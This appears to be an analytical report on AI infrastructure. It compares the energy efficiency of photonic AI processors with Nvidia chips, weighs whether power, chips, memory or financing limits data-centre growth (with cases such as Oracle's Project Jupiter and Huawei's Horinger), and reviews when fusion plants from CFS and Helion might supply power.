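The processor ran ResNet, which recognises images, BERT, which processes language, and a program that learned to play Atari games. Liu and colleagues report that, without retraining, ResNet-18 on the processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It did worse on harder tasks. heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* puts its accuracy at 90% of a conventional processor's for image classification, but just under 30% for questions in natural language.

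In Science Media Centre Spain's *Photonic chips developed to improve computing speed and reduce power consumption* (2025), José Capmany, a photonics professor in Valencia, called the results very promising but "not yet fully competitive" on transformers. Transformers are the type of network behind today's chatbots, so this is a serious weakness for a chip meant to reduce AI's electricity use.

#### Comparison with Nvidia's chips

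The table compares Lightmatter's processor with three Nvidia chips. The 16-bit figures for the A100 (2020) and H100 (2022) come from Hadia and colleagues. The GB300 figures are based on the speeds and 1,400 W chip power that SemiAnalysis gives.

| Chip | Number format | Trillion operations per second | Power (W) | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 16-bit block | 65.5 | 79.6 | 0.82 |
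| A100 | 16-bit | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 989.5 | 700 | 1.41 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 700 | 2.83 |
| GB300 | 16-bit | 2,500 | 1,400 | 1.79 |
| GB300 | 8-bit | 5,000 | 1,400 | 3.57 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 15,000 | 1,400 | 10.7 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, Lightmatter's processor does about 58% as much work per joule as the H100 and 46% as much as the GB300. Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena, gave heise online a much more favourable comparison, calculating that the processor was three times as fast as the A100 and ten times as energy efficient. He seems to have used the A100's ordinary 32-bit speed of about 19.5 trillion operations per second. AI on that chip mostly uses 16-bit matrix arithmetic, which is 16 times as fast.

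The number formats also differ. In ordinary 16-bit floating point, each number has its own scale, so a list can contain both very large and very small values. Lightmatter uses adaptive block floating point, in which a block of numbers shares a scale set by the largest. If a block contains 8, 2 and 0.001, the last may round to zero. The processor amplifies the analogue result before converting it to digital, which recovers some of this lost detail but risks cutting off the largest values. Its "16-bit" operations are therefore less precise than Nvidia's. If Nvidia's 8-bit arithmetic is the fairer comparison, Lightmatter's processor performs 29% as many operations per joule as the H100 and 23% as many as the GB300.

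Lightmatter's processor is at a disadvantage because its control chips use a 12-nanometre process, several generations older than the one Nvidia used for the H100, and newer transistors generally need less energy to switch. If a newer process halved its 78 W power draw, the processor would reach about 1.6 trillion operations per joule, better than the H100 and close to the GB300 in 16-bit arithmetic. Halving is a generous assumption, because lasers and analogue circuits gain less than digital logic does from smaller transistors.

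The power figures also cover different things. Nvidia's are maximum ratings that include the memory chips beside the processor, while Lightmatter's are for a package without main memory. The 1.6 W of optical power counts only the light, not the electricity the lasers use to produce it. If the 78 W leaves out that electricity, and the lasers turn 20% of it into light, they would draw another 8 W and the result would fall to 0.76. Chemnitz noted that Lightmatter had not disclosed enough for outsiders to evaluate the technology conclusively.

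#### Lightmatter's reply

Nick Harris, Lightmatter's chief executive, calls the processor a "look-ahead at what may come tomorrow". He says memory access and data movement use at least as much energy as the calculations in AI, so even a perfect processor would leave much of AI's energy use unchanged. The company's current business is optical interconnects. Harris also argues that photonics will benefit as AI moves to 4-bit numbers, because the energy needed for photonic computing rises exponentially with precision. Sending several colours of light through each core could also add capacity without a proportional rise in power.

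The argument about precision is sound but incomplete, because electronic chips also benefit from 4-bit numbers. The GB300 does six times as many operations per joule with 4 bits as with 16. Lightmatter's processor would have to improve thirteenfold to match it. Lower precision would also do little to reduce the energy used by the circuits that keep the photonic parts stable.

### Processors with simpler or fewer conversions

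Lightelligence's processor, PACE, reduces the work of conversion by using one-bit inputs, so each input beam is either on or off. The light passes through a 64 × 64 array of modulators, and detectors add the results. Electronics then compare each total with a threshold to produce the ones and zeros for the next round. PACE repeats this until the answer settles. Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) report in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* that a round takes as little as 3 billionths of a second.

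The procedure suits Ising problems, which involve finding the best arrangement of many elements that can each be in one of two states. Some logistics problems take this form. Dumé reports that PACE solved one type of Ising problem 500 times faster than the best systems using graphics processors.

PACE's energy advantage is smaller. It does 8.19 trillion operations per second, and Hadia and colleagues give its efficiency as 2.38 trillion operations per joule with the lasers included and 4.21 trillion without them. These figures imply that PACE uses about 3.4 W in total, including 1.5 W for the lasers. The efficiency figures come from the working system, but Hadia and colleagues could not confirm that they cover all the electricity drawn from the wall. PACE is also hard to compare with the GB300 because PACE uses one-bit inputs, while each GB300 operation is a much more demanding calculation.

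Lightelligence first released PACE in 2021. Lightelligence's *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2026) reports that the company's newer Tianshu card has a 128 × 128 array and responds faster than commercial graphics processors on some algorithms, though this claim is also about speed rather than energy use.

#### MIT's fully optical network

Saumil Bandyopadhyay and colleagues at MIT built a chip that runs a three-layer network without conversions between layers. Programmable beam splitters multiply the matrices. Between layers, a small share of the light falls on photodiodes, and the resulting current changes how the chip transmits the rest. This performs the nonlinear step without sending the data to a digital processor. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* reports that the chip completed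 the key computations for a classification task in under half a nanosecond, with over 92% accuracy.

The network has only six channels. According to the preprint *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (2022), the system loses 10 decibels of light from end to end, so only a tenth gets through. Small manufacturing errors also distort the matrices. With direct programming, the fidelity between the intended and actual matrix averaged 0.900, and corrections raised it to 0.987. A much deeper network would need more light added along the way, and more of these errors could build up. The speed and accuracy were measured, but "extreme energy efficiency" is still a hope for larger versions.

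#### Microsoft's analogue optical computer

Microsoft's machine sends the same data round a loop many times before converting it to digital form. The brightness of 16 tiny LEDs represents its inputs. Their light spreads across a small screen whose pixels act as weights, and 16 detectors add up the light from each column. Analogue electronics then apply the nonlinear function and set the LEDs for the next round. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine converts the result only when the numbers have stopped changing, so many rounds need only one conversion.

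*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that classified images of digits and clothes, reconstructed part of a medical test image and settled simulated financial transactions. It holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision and can handle 4,096 by working through them in batches. For the image tasks, a conventional computer first used 12,544 weights to reduce each picture to 16 numbers, so the optical part did only a small share of the arithmetic.

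The often-repeated figure of 500 trillion operations per joule is a projection for a machine that Microsoft has not built. Kalinin and colleagues compare it with 4.5 trillion for the latest graphics processors at the same 8-bit precision. The projected machine would have 25 modules, draw 800 W and hold 100 million weights, about 390,000 times as many as the prototype can hold at once. They also assume components that run at 2 gigahertz, while the LEDs in the prototype have a bandwidth of 0.2 gigahertz. The design works only with networks that settle towards a stable answer, which excludes most present language models.

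### Machines offered to data centres in 2026

The German company Q.ANT has installed its second-generation processors at the Leibniz Supercomputing Center. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) calls this "rigorous production evaluation" and says photonic computing can make power consumption up to 90 times lower. The processor has run a diffusion model, the type that generates images, and a commercial forecasting model called TiRex, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Q.ANT’s Photonic Chip Achieves 30× Efficiency for Matrix Operations*.

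By Q.ANT's own specifications, its processor is far less energy-efficient than Nvidia's H100. The June 2026 data sheet lists a speed of 8 billion operations per second and a power consumption of 150 W for the processor card (Q.ANT, 2026). That is about 53 million operations per joule, while the H100 performs roughly 26,000 times as many in 16-bit arithmetic. Companies count operations differently, but even if each of Q.ANT's operations did the work of a thousand of Nvidia's, the H100 would still be 26 times as efficient. The claim of 90 times lower power must therefore refer to what the technology might do, or to a much narrower comparison.

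Lumai, a company that grew out of research at the University of Oxford, sends light through open space inside its machine instead of along channels on a chip. This makes it easier to build a large array. Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026) says its Iris Nova server runs language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in real time. These models are much larger than the ones Lightmatter reported. An optical engine does the heavy matrix multiplication, and a digital processor handles control and software. Lumai recommends the server for prefill, the stage at which a language model reads a prompt before it starts to answer. The company claims energy savings of "up to 90%" but gives no measurements to support this.

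Lumai's most impressive numbers are for its next two servers, Aura and Tetra. In *Designed for the Inference Era*, the company promises up to 100 trillion operations per joule, and a billion billion operations per second within 10 kW. It describes an array of up to 2,048 × 2,048 with the equivalent of 4-bit or 8-bit precision. At 1 pJ per conversion, the converters in such an array would use only about 5% of the energy Lumai's target allows, so the target doesn't depend on unusually good converters.

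Including its share of the server's power, a GB300 draws 2.12 kW and performs about 7 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. Lumai's next servers would be about 14 times as efficient if the company met its target at 4-bit precision. That would greatly reduce the energy used for matrix multiplication, but buyers can't yet check the servers' efficiency.

### Whether larger arrays will deliver the saving

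Homodyne processors are the clearest practical examples of the 1/N argument. *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (2026) estimates that a single computing unit achieves about 3 trillion operations per joule, similar to a leading graphics processor. If an array reused each converted number 100 times, the figure would rise to about 250 trillion.

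Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*, have since built a chip with 256 × 256 units. They report 6-bit accuracy across 256 × 100 channels, a speed of 1,000 to 6,000 trillion operations per second, and an efficiency of 330 trillion operations per joule from sharing conversions across the array. They also tested it with a small language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. The lower speed assumes that 25,600 units all work together at 20 billion steps a second. Hamerly, in *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor*, calls it a "potential" throughput, and the demonstration used only 64 transmitters. The accuracy is an advance for an array this large, but the efficiency figure is best treated as a projection until someone measures the power a complete machine uses at the speeds reported.

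The table compares the systems' headline efficiencies, in trillions of operations per joule. The systems differ in precision and in how operations are counted, so the comparison is only approximate.

| System | Efficiency | Status | What the power figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 0.82 | Measured | Six-chip package and light |
| PACE | 2.38 | Measured | Accelerator with lasers |
| Q.ANT, second generation | 0.00005 | Data sheet | Processor card |
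| Microsoft | 500 | Projected | 25 optical modules with electronics |
| Lumai Aura and Tetra | 100 | Projected | Server |
| Homodyne, 256 × 256 | 330 | Projected | Optical core and converters |

Measured figures can mislead as well. Hadia and colleagues list a vision chip called ACCEL at 74,800 trillion operations per joule, more than 50,000 times the H100's figure. But ACCEL did only one task, sorting images into three classes. Its developers credited over 99% of the operations to the optics by counting the digital operations that would be equivalent to what the light did as it passed through. That may be a reasonable way to describe a camera that recognises objects, but it is of little use for judging a chip that has to run any model its owner chooses.

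*On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026), from Queen's University in Canada, is the most detailed recent test of the scaling argument. It models a type of processor that sends many colours of light along many paths at once. Researchers had projected 262 trillion operations per second for one such machine, assuming every path worked simultaneously, but the experiment drove only one input modulator and one weight modulator at a time.

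Morison and colleagues added up the power used by the lasers, modulators, amplifiers, detectors and converters, and accounted for the noise from each. With present components, the best designs reached 3.9 trillion operations per joule at 2-bit precision, 2.5 trillion at 3 bits and 1.4 trillion at 4 bits. Nvidia's B300 does 12.3 trillion per joule in its 4-bit format, about 8.5 times as many as the photonic design. The two kinds of 4-bit arithmetic aren't identical, but the comparison favours photonics in one respect, because the photonic model leaves out memory, the host computer and cooling.

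In this model, adding colours beyond about ten hardly improved efficiency, because each colour on each path needs its own receiver. The number of receivers therefore grows as fast as the number of calculations. Splitting the light among more paths also weakens it, and the amplifiers that restore it use power and add noise. At 2 to 4 bits, receivers and converters took 39% to 56% of the power and optical amplifiers another 21% to 38%.

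This result applies to one family of designs, so it doesn't rule out the projections for homodyne chips or for Lumai's open-space optics, which distribute their energy use differently. But it shows that the 1/N formula is a poor guide to a whole processor's energy use unless the other energy uses also grow more slowly than the number of multiplications. Morison and colleagues expect the biggest gains from losing less light between components and from better amplifiers. In their model, moving from separately packaged chips to a more closely integrated design with lower losses raised efficiency by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

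## Which input is scarcest: power, chips, memory or money

Fusion plants and photonic chips would do little for AI's growth if companies had plenty of power but were short of something else, such as chips, memory or money. Each of these shortages would leave different signs.

### What each shortage would look like

| Scarcest input | What sits unused | What becomes more expensive | Why projects are late |
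|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Chips in storage | Sites that already have power | Waiting for electricity |
| Chips or memory | Buildings with power | New chips and memory | Waiting for chips |
| Money | Sites with power, and chips on sale | Loans | Waiting for lenders |

Idle equipment is a useful but incomplete sign of which input is scarcest. Each company plans its chip and power purchases together, so idle chips mostly reveal shortages it didn't expect. If Microsoft expects to be short of power next year, it can order fewer chips. No chips will then sit in storage, even though Microsoft could have run more of them with more power.

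The price of renting a chip is even harder to interpret. The rent covers the chip, the building and the electricity, so a shortage of any of them raises it. On the SemiAnalysis figures given earlier, cloud companies' rents at the end of 2025 were only 4% to 25% above cost. That doesn't suggest a severe shortage of installed computing, though long contracts would hide a recent rise in prices. Separate prices for new chips and for empty buildings with power would be a much better test of which is scarcer.

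### Chips with nowhere to plug in

The best-known evidence of idle chips is a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in a podcast interview in late 2025. He said that Microsoft had chips it couldn't use and lacked "warm shells to plug into", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling. The remark is good evidence that Microsoft had enough chips at the time, but it doesn't show how many were idle or whether the company was short of electricity, electricians or cooling equipment.

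Sites with power seem to sell at a premium. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a growing business in land that has a grid connection or will get one soon. Anthropic's recent deals show the same demand. Three of the five sites that the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic belong to TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which started out mining bitcoin and already had large power connections. Those three sites have 58% of the capacity. We would expect this if power were scarce, though without prices it is hard to tell how scarce.

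In April 2025 the IEA estimated that a data centre can be running in two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Epoch AI has estimated that the fastest builders can finish a gigawatt site in two years or less. Colossus 2, for example, passed a gigawatt of IT power within 20 months of xAI buying the warehouse.

An input with a long lead time causes a shortage only if buyers order it too late. Many did, because few utilities in 2020 were planning for gigawatt data centres. On-site generation is the main way to avoid the wait for grid power, but the IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of the planned American projects using gas had started clearing land or building. It doubts that on-site plants will be faster at scale, because turbines are also scarce.

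### Memory and packaging

An AI processor needs memory to work. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Manufacturers join the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of either memory or packaging limits the number of finished AI chips, even if factories can make enough processors.

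Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says chip packaging was the main limit a few years ago, and that the bottleneck then moved to power and later to data centres, according to Longport. The IEA reported in April 2026 that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed over the previous six months, and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027.

Dylan Patel predicts that chip manufacturing, rather than power, will be the main limit on AI scaling by 2027, according to an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026). Both TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, and the memory makers have little spare capacity. New factories take years to build, so high prices can't bring in much more supply by then.

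The memory shortage appeared around the time of Nadella's remark or soon after, so the two are compatible. Microsoft could have had too many chips for its buildings in late 2025 and yet have too few in 2027. A memory shortage would also ease a power shortage, because there would be fewer chips to plug in.

### Whether lenders will pay

If money were the constraint, sites with power and access to chips would stall because nobody would lend to them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks for this in Anthropic's expansion. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centre investment when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion.

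The largest deal pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and works like this:

1. A company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors. It receives the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
2. It buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment can go to another user or a buyer. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems with Google, covers the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

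Investors still lent the other $4.5 billion without such a guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The rate is higher partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

Separate companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build the five Fluidstack sites, which will have 1.43 GW of IT power. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The debt for the buildings is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, so chips and buildings together come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, not far below the $55 billion estimated earlier for Stargate.

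Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier AI. This is convincing for Anthropic, because investors arranged much of the debt before its revenue took off. It is less convincing for other companies, because few can offer lenders anything like Anthropic's annualised revenue, which passed $47 billion by May 2026. The deals also depend on guarantees from suppliers, who can't guarantee unlimited amounts. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW in this way by the end of 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost almost $700 billion.

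The biggest technology companies also need more outside money than before. Their infrastructure spending is growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, which reports another Epoch AI analysis. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Two years later, spending would be 1.9 times cash flow, so the companies would have to get nearly half the money elsewhere. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

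Lenders have kept lending so far. But a loss of confidence could make money the binding constraint within weeks, whereas a shortage of turbines or memory takes much longer to develop. The IEA warns that the pace of construction therefore now depends on market sentiment.

### Oracle's New Mexico project

Project Jupiter, the Oracle site that switched from gas turbines to fuel cells, is the clearest case of a large data centre with money but no power. Banks have reportedly lent it $18 billion, and Oracle has ordered 2.8 GW of fuel cells. It still lacks a 17-mile gas pipeline, according to P&GJ's *New Mexico Blocks Pipeline Segment for Project Jupiter Data Center*. The pipeline would cost $60 million, less than 0.04% of the $165 billion the developers have talked of investing.

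The pipeline's planned route crosses New Mexico state trust land. In March 2026, the State Land Office refused permission. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate pipelines, objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. The pipeline company, Transwestern, failed to resolve this by the May deadline, and FERC began a full review that had to consider routes avoiding state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Transwestern told FERC there was no workable alternative.

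The state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the route again in July. The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) quotes her saying the project would bring "no significant benefits for state lands". She also objected to its water use and emissions. Transwestern then delayed the pipeline's opening from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027.

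In September Oracle sent the site's developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses when events beyond its control keep it from meeting a contract. A source told Reuters that Oracle can't cancel the lease, but the notice lets it pay a lower rent for longer if the site opens late (*Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*, 2026). In November the state and the developers asked to postpone the hearing on the air permit, and the finished buildings still had no power (Gentin, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026).

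Oracle might still get part of the site running by spending more. It is considering bringing in gas by truck, which costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). Oracle has powered a site near Salt Lake City this way for more than a year. If pipeline gas costs $4 per million BTU and trucked gas $16, a 1 GW site with small turbines would spend about $1.2 billion more a year on gas. The increase would be smaller with fuel cells, which use less gas. Leaving a site of that size idle wastes $1.2 billion in capital costs in less than six weeks.

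Trucks could plausibly supply the first building, but probably not the whole campus, because that would take too many deliveries. The pipeline could carry 400 million cubic feet a day. If a large trailer holds 400,000 cubic feet, matching that would take about a thousand deliveries a day.

Project Jupiter therefore meets the test for a power constraint at a single site. The developers lack permission to connect the fuel cells to the gas supply and run them, although New Mexico has enough gas and the fuel cells are on order. One stuck site does not show that Oracle as a whole is short of power, because Oracle can send chips meant for New Mexico to another data centre.

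### Are the reports of delay overblown?

In April 2026 several news outlets reported that half of the American data centre capacity planned for the year would be late or cancelled. The claim came from a Bloomberg article that used figures from the research firm Sightline Climate. About 12 GW was due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is badly wrong. According to their satellite analysis, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They argue that the missing projects were mostly announcements by inexperienced developers without finance, equipment or a grid connection, and that nobody should have expected these to open in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of the large cloud companies' own construction by only about 1%, and its forecast for data centres that other companies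 build and lease out by less than 5%.

They also show that many delays have little to do with electricity, so a late project isn't by itself evidence of a power shortage. In New Jersey, a developer promised the cloud company Nebius a 50 MW building in four months. The work took about ten or eleven, because some equipment arrived late and the cooling machinery took longer to install than the shell took to build. At a Core Scientific site in Texas, the causes of delay included bad weather and a redesign to suit Nvidia's chips.

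Their argument is strong against the headline but does not show that power is plentiful. SemiAnalysis leaves projects without a credible power supply out of its near-term forecast, so the forecast would stay the same if a power shortage kept those projects from opening. According to the same essay, new grid connections take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, which suggests that power is not plentiful there.

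SemiAnalysis also sells the forecast it defends. Its forecasts for Project Jupiter show how uncertain such predictions can be. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues expected the site to get its first power in 2029. By September, a different group of SemiAnalysis writers expected the first gas in spring 2027.

### China has the power but lacks the chips

China's shortage is almost the reverse of that in the United States. China adds far more generating capacity each year, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe as a strength that could help it close its gap in AI. So far, though, the extra power has not given China the largest AI data centres.

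Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, owns one of the country's largest AI sites at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity in early November 2026, and about 5.5% by the end of the month, after Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2.

Horinger is behind because, on the early November figures, it had 18% of Colossus 2's IT power and did only about 40% as much computing per megawatt. Multiplying the two gives the 7%. The lower efficiency comes from Huawei's chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) blame American export controls for the weaker chips. They also say Huawei can draw on abundant energy, so electricity is unlikely to explain the site's small size. They put the campus's IT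 capacity for AI at up to 286 MW. If 170 MW of that is in use, the rest could be powered space that still lacks chips, or unfinished buildings.

Other evidence supports a chip shortage. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and each one is slower, so its total computing output is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. Huawei has also postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e of foreign computing in 2026, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. They would have less reason to do this if they could fill data centres at home with chips.

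The Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly built a 1 GW data centre using only Chinese chips, which may be a counterexample. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, says only part of it is switched on and describes several clusters of 10,000 chips. At 2 kW per chip, each cluster would need about 20 MW, so it would take 50 clusters to use a gigawatt. Even filled with chips as efficient as those at Horinger, the site would have about a third of Colossus 2's capacity. It shows that a Chinese company can build a gigawatt site, but not yet that the company can get enough chips to use all that power.

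The comparison shows that plentiful electricity does not produce much AI computing without good chips. It doesn't show whether American companies have enough electricity, because they can buy the Nvidia chips that export controls keep from China. To answer that, we would need to know how much faster American computing would grow with China's supply of power, which we can't estimate from Horinger.

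China's electricity supply could matter more later. Epoch AI projects that the gap between Huawei and Nvidia in usable high-bandwidth memory will narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Huawei's sites need about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing, but a country with spare electricity can tolerate the extra demand if it can make enough chips.

### How the scarcest input varies

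The scarcest input need not be the same for every company. xAI could get chips and money, so it put its effort into finding power quickly. A small developer with a good site may be unable to borrow, while Huawei has the energy but can't make enough chips.

A leading AI developer can also keep growing during a shortage that limits everyone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the computing capacity used by Anthropic and OpenAI has been growing faster than the world's total because they have been taking a larger share of it. For now they can outbid other users, so they are limited largely by what they can afford. Once they use most of the total, they can grow only as fast as the industry can add chips and power.

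Powered buildings were probably the scarcest input for large American companies in late 2025. During 2026 the memory shortage made chips a serious contender. If the IEA and Patel are right, chips could be scarcer than power in 2027, though some sites will still be waiting for electricity. A national average hides these differences, since a company may be short of power in Virginia and chips in Texas in the same month.

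### What executives say to different audiences

Executives know their own bottlenecks better than outsiders do, but they also have reasons to emphasise some more than others. When Nadella said that Microsoft lacked powered buildings, investors were worried that the industry had bought too many chips. A lack of powered buildings was a more reassuring explanation for idle chips than weak demand.

Oracle described its New Mexico project differently to different audiences. In May 2026 it told FERC that "time is of the essence" and that delay would put the project's aims at risk. In June it told investors that customers would get the site in the first half of 2027. In July Oracle (2026) asked state officials for an air permit and argued that the project would help keep the United States at the forefront of innovation. In September, on the day the force majeure notice became public, Oracle said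 the project was still on schedule.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other, but each suited what Oracle wanted from its listeners. The force majeure notice is better evidence that power was a problem, because Oracle had something to lose by sending it. Oracle's shares fell by about 4% that day.

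## When fusion could supply data centres, and at what price

Fusion can't help data centres that are short of power today. No company plans to run a fusion power plant before 2028, and the first ones will be small. Fusion could matter to AI later if companies can build many plants quickly and sell the electricity at a price people will pay.

### The schedule in December 2026

CFS was still assembling SPARC in July 2026. Schatz (2026) reported in *Fusion is ready. Is Trump's Washington?* that the company aimed to switch it on in 2027 and then get more energy out of the reaction than it put in. At the end of August, Shankland wrote that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". The first runs will only produce a plasma, and the operators will then raise the power step by step, so the first serious attempt at a Q above 1 will come some time after the start.

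ARC, the power plant, is due in the early 2030s. Axios' *Fusion isn't here — but leading startup is making construction progress* reported in December 2025 that the SPARC site was about three-quarters finished and the work on ARC about 10% done. CFS broke ground for SPARC in 2021, so SPARC will have taken about six years. If ARC takes as long, counting from 2026, it will open in 2032. If CFS has to wait for SPARC's results before settling ARC's details, 2034 is more realistic.

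Helion's dates for its Orion plant refer to different events. Its contract with Microsoft requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of 2028, and Scientific American gives 2029 for the full 50 MW. During 2026 Helion removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. According to Neuhauser, Helion now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them. A Helion director told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach 50 MW in 2028, and that full power would not come before 2029 or 2030. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) calls even the latest date, the end of 2030, a lofty goal that depends heavily on government support.

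Helion has mostly solved the problem of getting permission to build its Orion plant. Washington State gave Orion two licences for handling radioactive material in June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, 2026). American regulators treat fusion plants more like particle accelerators than fission reactors, which makes licensing much simpler.

Connecting to the grid may be slower. In April 2026, a fusion company applied for an American grid connection for the first time, according to a headline in Marshall (2026), *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*. If that application takes 55 months, as was typical in 2023, the company would get its connection in late 2030.

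### How earlier promises turned out

| Milestone | Date first given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion: net electricity from Polaris | 2024 | Not shown, and no longer the stated goal |
| Helion: electricity for Microsoft | 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power by the end of 2030 |
| CFS: SPARC running | 2025 | Planned for 2027 |
| CFS: ARC running | Early 2030s | Unchanged |

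Helion (2021) announced the 2024 target when it raised $500 million to finish Polaris. In July 2025, Helion (2025) still said it was on track to deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028.

Helion has since changed its goal for Polaris. Its *Frequently asked questions* says that "net electricity" was a poorly defined term and that Polaris will instead demonstrate "electricity from fusion". This is a much easier test. Suppose a pulse uses 50 MJ and the capacitors recover 45 MJ, of which 0.1 MJ came from fusion. Polaris would pass despite losing 5 MJ. Helion is right that people measure "net" in different ways, but it could have chosen one definition and kept the goal.

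CFS's record is better. SPARC has slipped by two years, a modest delay for the first machine of its kind, and the company has produced finished magnets. But it has not moved ARC's date, so it now has two years less to learn from SPARC before ARC is supposed to run.

Helion also started building its power plant, Orion, before it had settled how the core of the plant would work. GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* describes a new machine, less than an eighth the size of Polaris, for studying how the plasma rings form and merge. Helion had researched this on earlier prototypes, but new results raised further questions, and building a small machine is a sensible way to answer them quickly. The company expected to have about two years to use the answers in Orion's final design.

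### From a hot plasma to a working plant

A Q above 1 would show that a machine can briefly produce more fusion energy than is used to heat its fuel, but a power plant has to do this for most of the year and make its own fuel.

#### Running for long enough

Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within the next decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) quotes an interview in which he says "you cannot sell anything" from a source like that.

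Helion has responded to this kind of criticism by saying that its plant will store the energy from each pulse and release it smoothly. That is a reasonable answer for the grid, but the machine would have to fire extremely often. If each pulse left 5 MJ to sell, Orion would need ten pulses a second to supply 50 MW. Trenta, the prototype before Polaris, completed 10,000 high-power pulses in two years, a number Orion would reach in 17 minutes. Helion has developed switches meant to survive hundreds of millions of pulses, but Orion would fire 300 million in about a year.

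#### Surviving the neutrons

Fast neutrons weaken the materials around the plasma and make them radioactive. No existing facility bombards materials with as many 14.1 MeV neutrons as a power plant would, so engineers don't know how long the parts will last. Repairs are slow because the damaged parts sit deep inside the machine and people can't safely go near them. Mohamed Abdou, an emeritus professor of engineering at UCLA, warns that one failure inside the plasma chamber could shut the whole plant for months. Two repairs a year, each lasting three months, would halve the plant's output.

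Helion's preferred fuel would produce fewer neutrons, but the company also plans to use tritium, especially at first. It lists finding materials that survive the fusion environment as one of its remaining risks.

#### Removing the heat

In most designs, a coolant carries heat from the blanket to the turbine, and pumping it takes power. *A costing framework for fusion power plants* (2026) works through a plant with 1,290 MW of fusion power, which generates 828 MW of electricity. The pumps use 290 MW of that, or 35%, and other systems use another 32 MW. That leaves about 500 MW, some of which must power the equipment that compresses the plasma.

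#### Breeding tritium

A 400 MW plant running all year would burn about 55 kg of tritium at the 40% conversion efficiency assumed earlier. The world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms, so every plant that uses this fuel has to make its own.

Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus but releases only one neutron to breed a replacement, and some neutrons will miss the lithium. Designers therefore add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when one strikes them. The plant also has to extract the new tritium from the blanket and lose almost none of it on the way back to the plasma.

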